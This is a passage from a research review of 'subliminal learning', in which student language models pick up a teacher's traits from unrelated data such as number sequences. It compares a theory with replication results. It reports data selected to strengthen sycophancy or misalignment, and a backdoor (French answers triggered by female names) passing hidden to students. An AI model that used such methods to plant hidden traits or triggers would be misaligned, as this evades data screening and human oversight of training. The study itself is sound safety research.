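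The log-linear account also assumes that $\psi$ is roughly the same in different models, so data that favour a trait in one model should favour it in others. This prediction held for pairs of preferred and rejected answers in ordinary language. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected such pairs by their log-linear scores and observed effects across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that pairs selected this way for sycophancy or misalignment strengthened the trait in every student model tested.

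The assumption seems weaker for number sequences, which usually transfer a trait much better within one pretrained model than between models. Models that learn from similar text may link the same sentences with flattery, but there is no reason to expect them to link the same numbers with cats. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether such links are accidental by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama.

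They interpret this as evidence that random structure in the weights carries the signal. The sum of squares is consistent with this, because it requires only that teacher and student share the structure. But noise might also make the model less certain about its next number, which would increase the signal for a different reason. Measuring the uncertainty of the noisy model's predictions would help distinguish these explanations.

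In notes on a lecture about the log-linear account by its co-author Abhishek Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) point out that the low-dimensional structure is absent in untrained models and develops during pretraining. The account therefore doesn't extend to the digit networks, which start from random weights.

### Which inputs work best

Li and colleagues' Qwen student reached 91.1 per cent cat answers in the number-sequence run. They also compared three kinds of request to the biased teacher.

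| Requests to the teacher | Student's cat answers |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 90.8% |
| Random gibberish | 63.1% |
| Medical questions | 34.3% |
| No biased data | 3.2% |

Li and colleagues see this as support for their idea that varied, unstructured inputs probe more of the network. The medical result fits, but gibberish transferred less than lists of numbers, even though it should excite at least as many directions. In the September 2026 replication, van der Weijden and colleagues restricted the numbers to two digits and then to one. Transfer grew stronger at each reduction for nearly every animal, although they had expected the restriction to leave less room for a signal and weaken transfer.

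The formula for $v^\top\Delta h$ suggests alternative explanations that do not depend on the variety of the inputs. An input helps if the prompt noticeably changes the next-token probabilities there and the model processes the input much as it processes the test question. Grammar and facts almost determine many of the words in medical answers, so a preference for cats can change few of them. When the teacher answers with one-digit numbers, it chooses among only a few tokens, so the student sees many examples of each. Measuring $\|G_iv\|^2$ for the three types of request would test the explanation for medical answers.

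Li and colleagues' argument that a large vocabulary removes the digit network's bottleneck is also doubtful. It assumes that the output matrix $W$ is random, so that $W^\top W$ weights every direction almost equally. But even for a random $W$ with 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, $W^\top W$ would weight some directions about twice as much as others, and the correlations between the rows of a trained matrix should make the imbalance much larger.

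Unrelated tokens can have linked scores too. According to Amjith and colleagues, Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087". Such pairs are evidence against independent rows, although Schrodi and colleagues showed that subliminal learning does not need them.

There is a more basic problem with the argument. A student trained on next-token probabilities does not learn through $W^\top W$, but through

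$$W^\top\big(\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W,$$

which gives almost no weight to tokens with tiny probabilities. If ten digits and a comma share nearly all the probability, the matrix has an effective rank of at most 10 at that position, however large the vocabulary is. As in the digit network, the student can still learn about more directions by training on many different positions. The size of the vocabulary therefore can't explain why number sequences transfer a trait so well.

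### Shared context

The factor $z_i\cdot z$ predicts that transfer should depend on how similar the test is to the training data. Nief and colleagues found a strong dependence. They fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under one of three neutral system prompts, then asked the students about animals under all three. With LoRA rank 8, the students mentioned wolves in the following percentages of their answers.

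| Prompt during fine-tuning | Test with Qwen prompt | Test with ChatGPT prompt | Test with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9 | 97.9 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 18.0 | 19.9 |

The test prompt affects how often a model mentions wolves, so the fair comparison is within each column. In all three columns, the student trained under the same prompt scored highest.

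The theory explains why shared opening text matters so much. In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The opening words of a system prompt therefore produce the same activations whether the user then asks for numbers or asks about animals. At those positions $z_i$ equals $z$, and the contributions from thousands of training examples all have the same sign.

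Nief and colleagues confirmed the location by switching the LoRA update on and off at individual tokens. Students kept most of their preference for cats or eagles when the update was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and lost almost all of it when the update was active everywhere except at that word. The effect came mainly from the first half of the layers. Schrodi and colleagues also found that early layers were critical and that training a single one was enough.

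However, using the same text in training and testing is not sufficient. When the name "Claude" replaced "Qwen" in both, wolves appeared in 65.6 per cent of answers. When the shared text was "You are helpful.", they appeared in 12.8 per cent, and when it was a paragraph of nonsense, in 10.2 per cent. Perhaps a model's stated preferences depend heavily on its assumed identity, so that changes at its name have more effect. The simplified formula has no term for this.

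This sensitivity limits what a failed test can show. A student that never mentions wolves under one system prompt may mention them in almost every answer under another.

### How well the effect replicates

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general finding. They then extended it to actors, politicians, sequences of chess moves and two other models. Each student trained on 10,000 examples with LoRA rank 8, and a control student trained on data from an unbiased model.

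The strength of transfer varied widely. Preferences for politicians transferred significantly better than preferences for animals. Qwen students of a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for control students. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. When the teacher's preferred animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, Qwen students named it less often than the controls did. The one-step theorem does not rule out such reversals for individual traits.

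Qwen showed the largest effects, Gemma smaller ones, and Ministral-8B almost none. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that whatever makes Ministral different might help prevent subliminal learning. But they used the same learning rate and rank for every model, and Ministral may need different settings. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe, who tuned their settings for each model and used 30,000 examples, later raised Llama's preference for the teacher's animal to almost 100 per cent.

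In the animal experiments with Qwen, the share of valid one-animal answers was about 99 per cent in the controls but about 50 per cent in students of biased teachers. Many of the invalid replies mentioned the trait in an unexpected form, so the students had changed in more ways than their choice of animal.

### Predictions and results

The table compares the theory with the evidence from language models, including results from earlier sections.

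| Factor | Prediction | Result in language models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | The first step cannot point away from the teacher. Without a shared start, there is no guarantee. | Numbers transfer traits far better within one pretrained model, but some transfer occurs between different ones. | Good |
| Distance | The guarantee weakens as the teacher moves away. | A prompted teacher does not move at all. No experiment has varied the distance of a fine-tuned teacher on its own. | Untested |
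| Learning rate | Progress increases with the rate up to a limit set by the steepest direction. | Very low rates barely change the student, and very high ones damage it. The best range depends on the optimizer and rank. | Partial |
| Width | With independent random output weights, outputs decouple as the network widens. | A trained word preference did not fade in models with up to almost 7 billion weights. | Poor, probably because trained output weights are not independent |
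| Rank | A low rank helps if it still allows the teacher's change. | With tuned learning rates and little data, low ranks transfer a prompted preference best. | Good |
| Data | New examples help more than repeated ones, and probabilities more than samples. | Both hold in most experiments. | Good |
| Input type | Inputs help if the trait changes the outputs there and the model processes them as it does the test. | Numbers beat gibberish and medical text, fewer digits work better, and a shared system prompt matters greatly. | Good for context, poor for the idea that variety is what counts |

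Most of the good matches between the theory and the results are in the direction of an effect. None of the language-model experiments used the theory to predict, before training a student, how strong its preference would be.

### Why a preference transfers more easily than a skill

Giving a pretrained student a preference for cats may only require moving its activations along one or a few directions, because it can already represent cats and write about them. The rest of the network then produces answers that express the preference. According to the projection formula, such a trait can transfer completely even when most of the teacher's other differences from the student do not.

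Students can even fail to pick up whether their teacher loves or hates cats. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42 per cent of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the untuned model. The teacher's attitude made a clear difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers if the teacher loved it and 3 per cent if the teacher hated it.

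The topic was also visible in the students' weights. Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words by the size of the LoRA update along each word's direction in the model. The teacher's animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured transfer between every pair of 30 traits and found clusters of related traits. We would expect such clusters if related traits have similar directions.

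A skill the student has never had is a harder test. Syla and Li think subliminal experiments are best understood as strengthening tendencies already latent in the model, not as transmitting new information. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested this with a function that could not have occurred in any training text. The function was a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and they trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher on 50,000 examples of it.

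The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests. The researchers removed everything that contained digits or task-related words and trained students on the remaining text, using either the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens or the sampled tokens alone. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model's answers explain.

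| Model | $R^2$ on new inputs | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Not measurable | 0.1% |
| Teacher | 0.92 | Not stated |
| Student, teacher's probabilities | 0.38 | 100% |
| Student, sampled tokens | 0.00 | 100% |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 | Not applicable |

The student trained on probabilities did better than the best linear formula, so it had learned part of the random network's nonlinear behaviour. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results. New information can therefore pass through unrelated text, contrary to a strict reading of Syla and Li's view, although most of the function did not transfer.

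The student trained on sampled tokens always replied with four whole numbers, but its answers were no better than always guessing the average. The format probably depends on a few strong directions, while the function depends on many weak ones that sampling noise can hide.

A single steering vector cannot fully replace what the student learned. Dubiński and colleagues optimized a vector directly on the task, and it matched the student on ordinary test inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.39. On inputs from outside the training range, it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the student. They also tested a backdoor like the one in Feng and colleagues' experiment, with French answers triggered by female names. The student answered in French for 23.5 per cent of questions with female names and for none with male names, so it had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour.

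Sampled tokens can still transfer a skill that the student partly has. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. The students' counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent when both models' LoRA updates covered only the attention layers, and to 44.1 per cent when they covered all layers. A control student with updates to all layers, trained on the untuned model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6 per cent.
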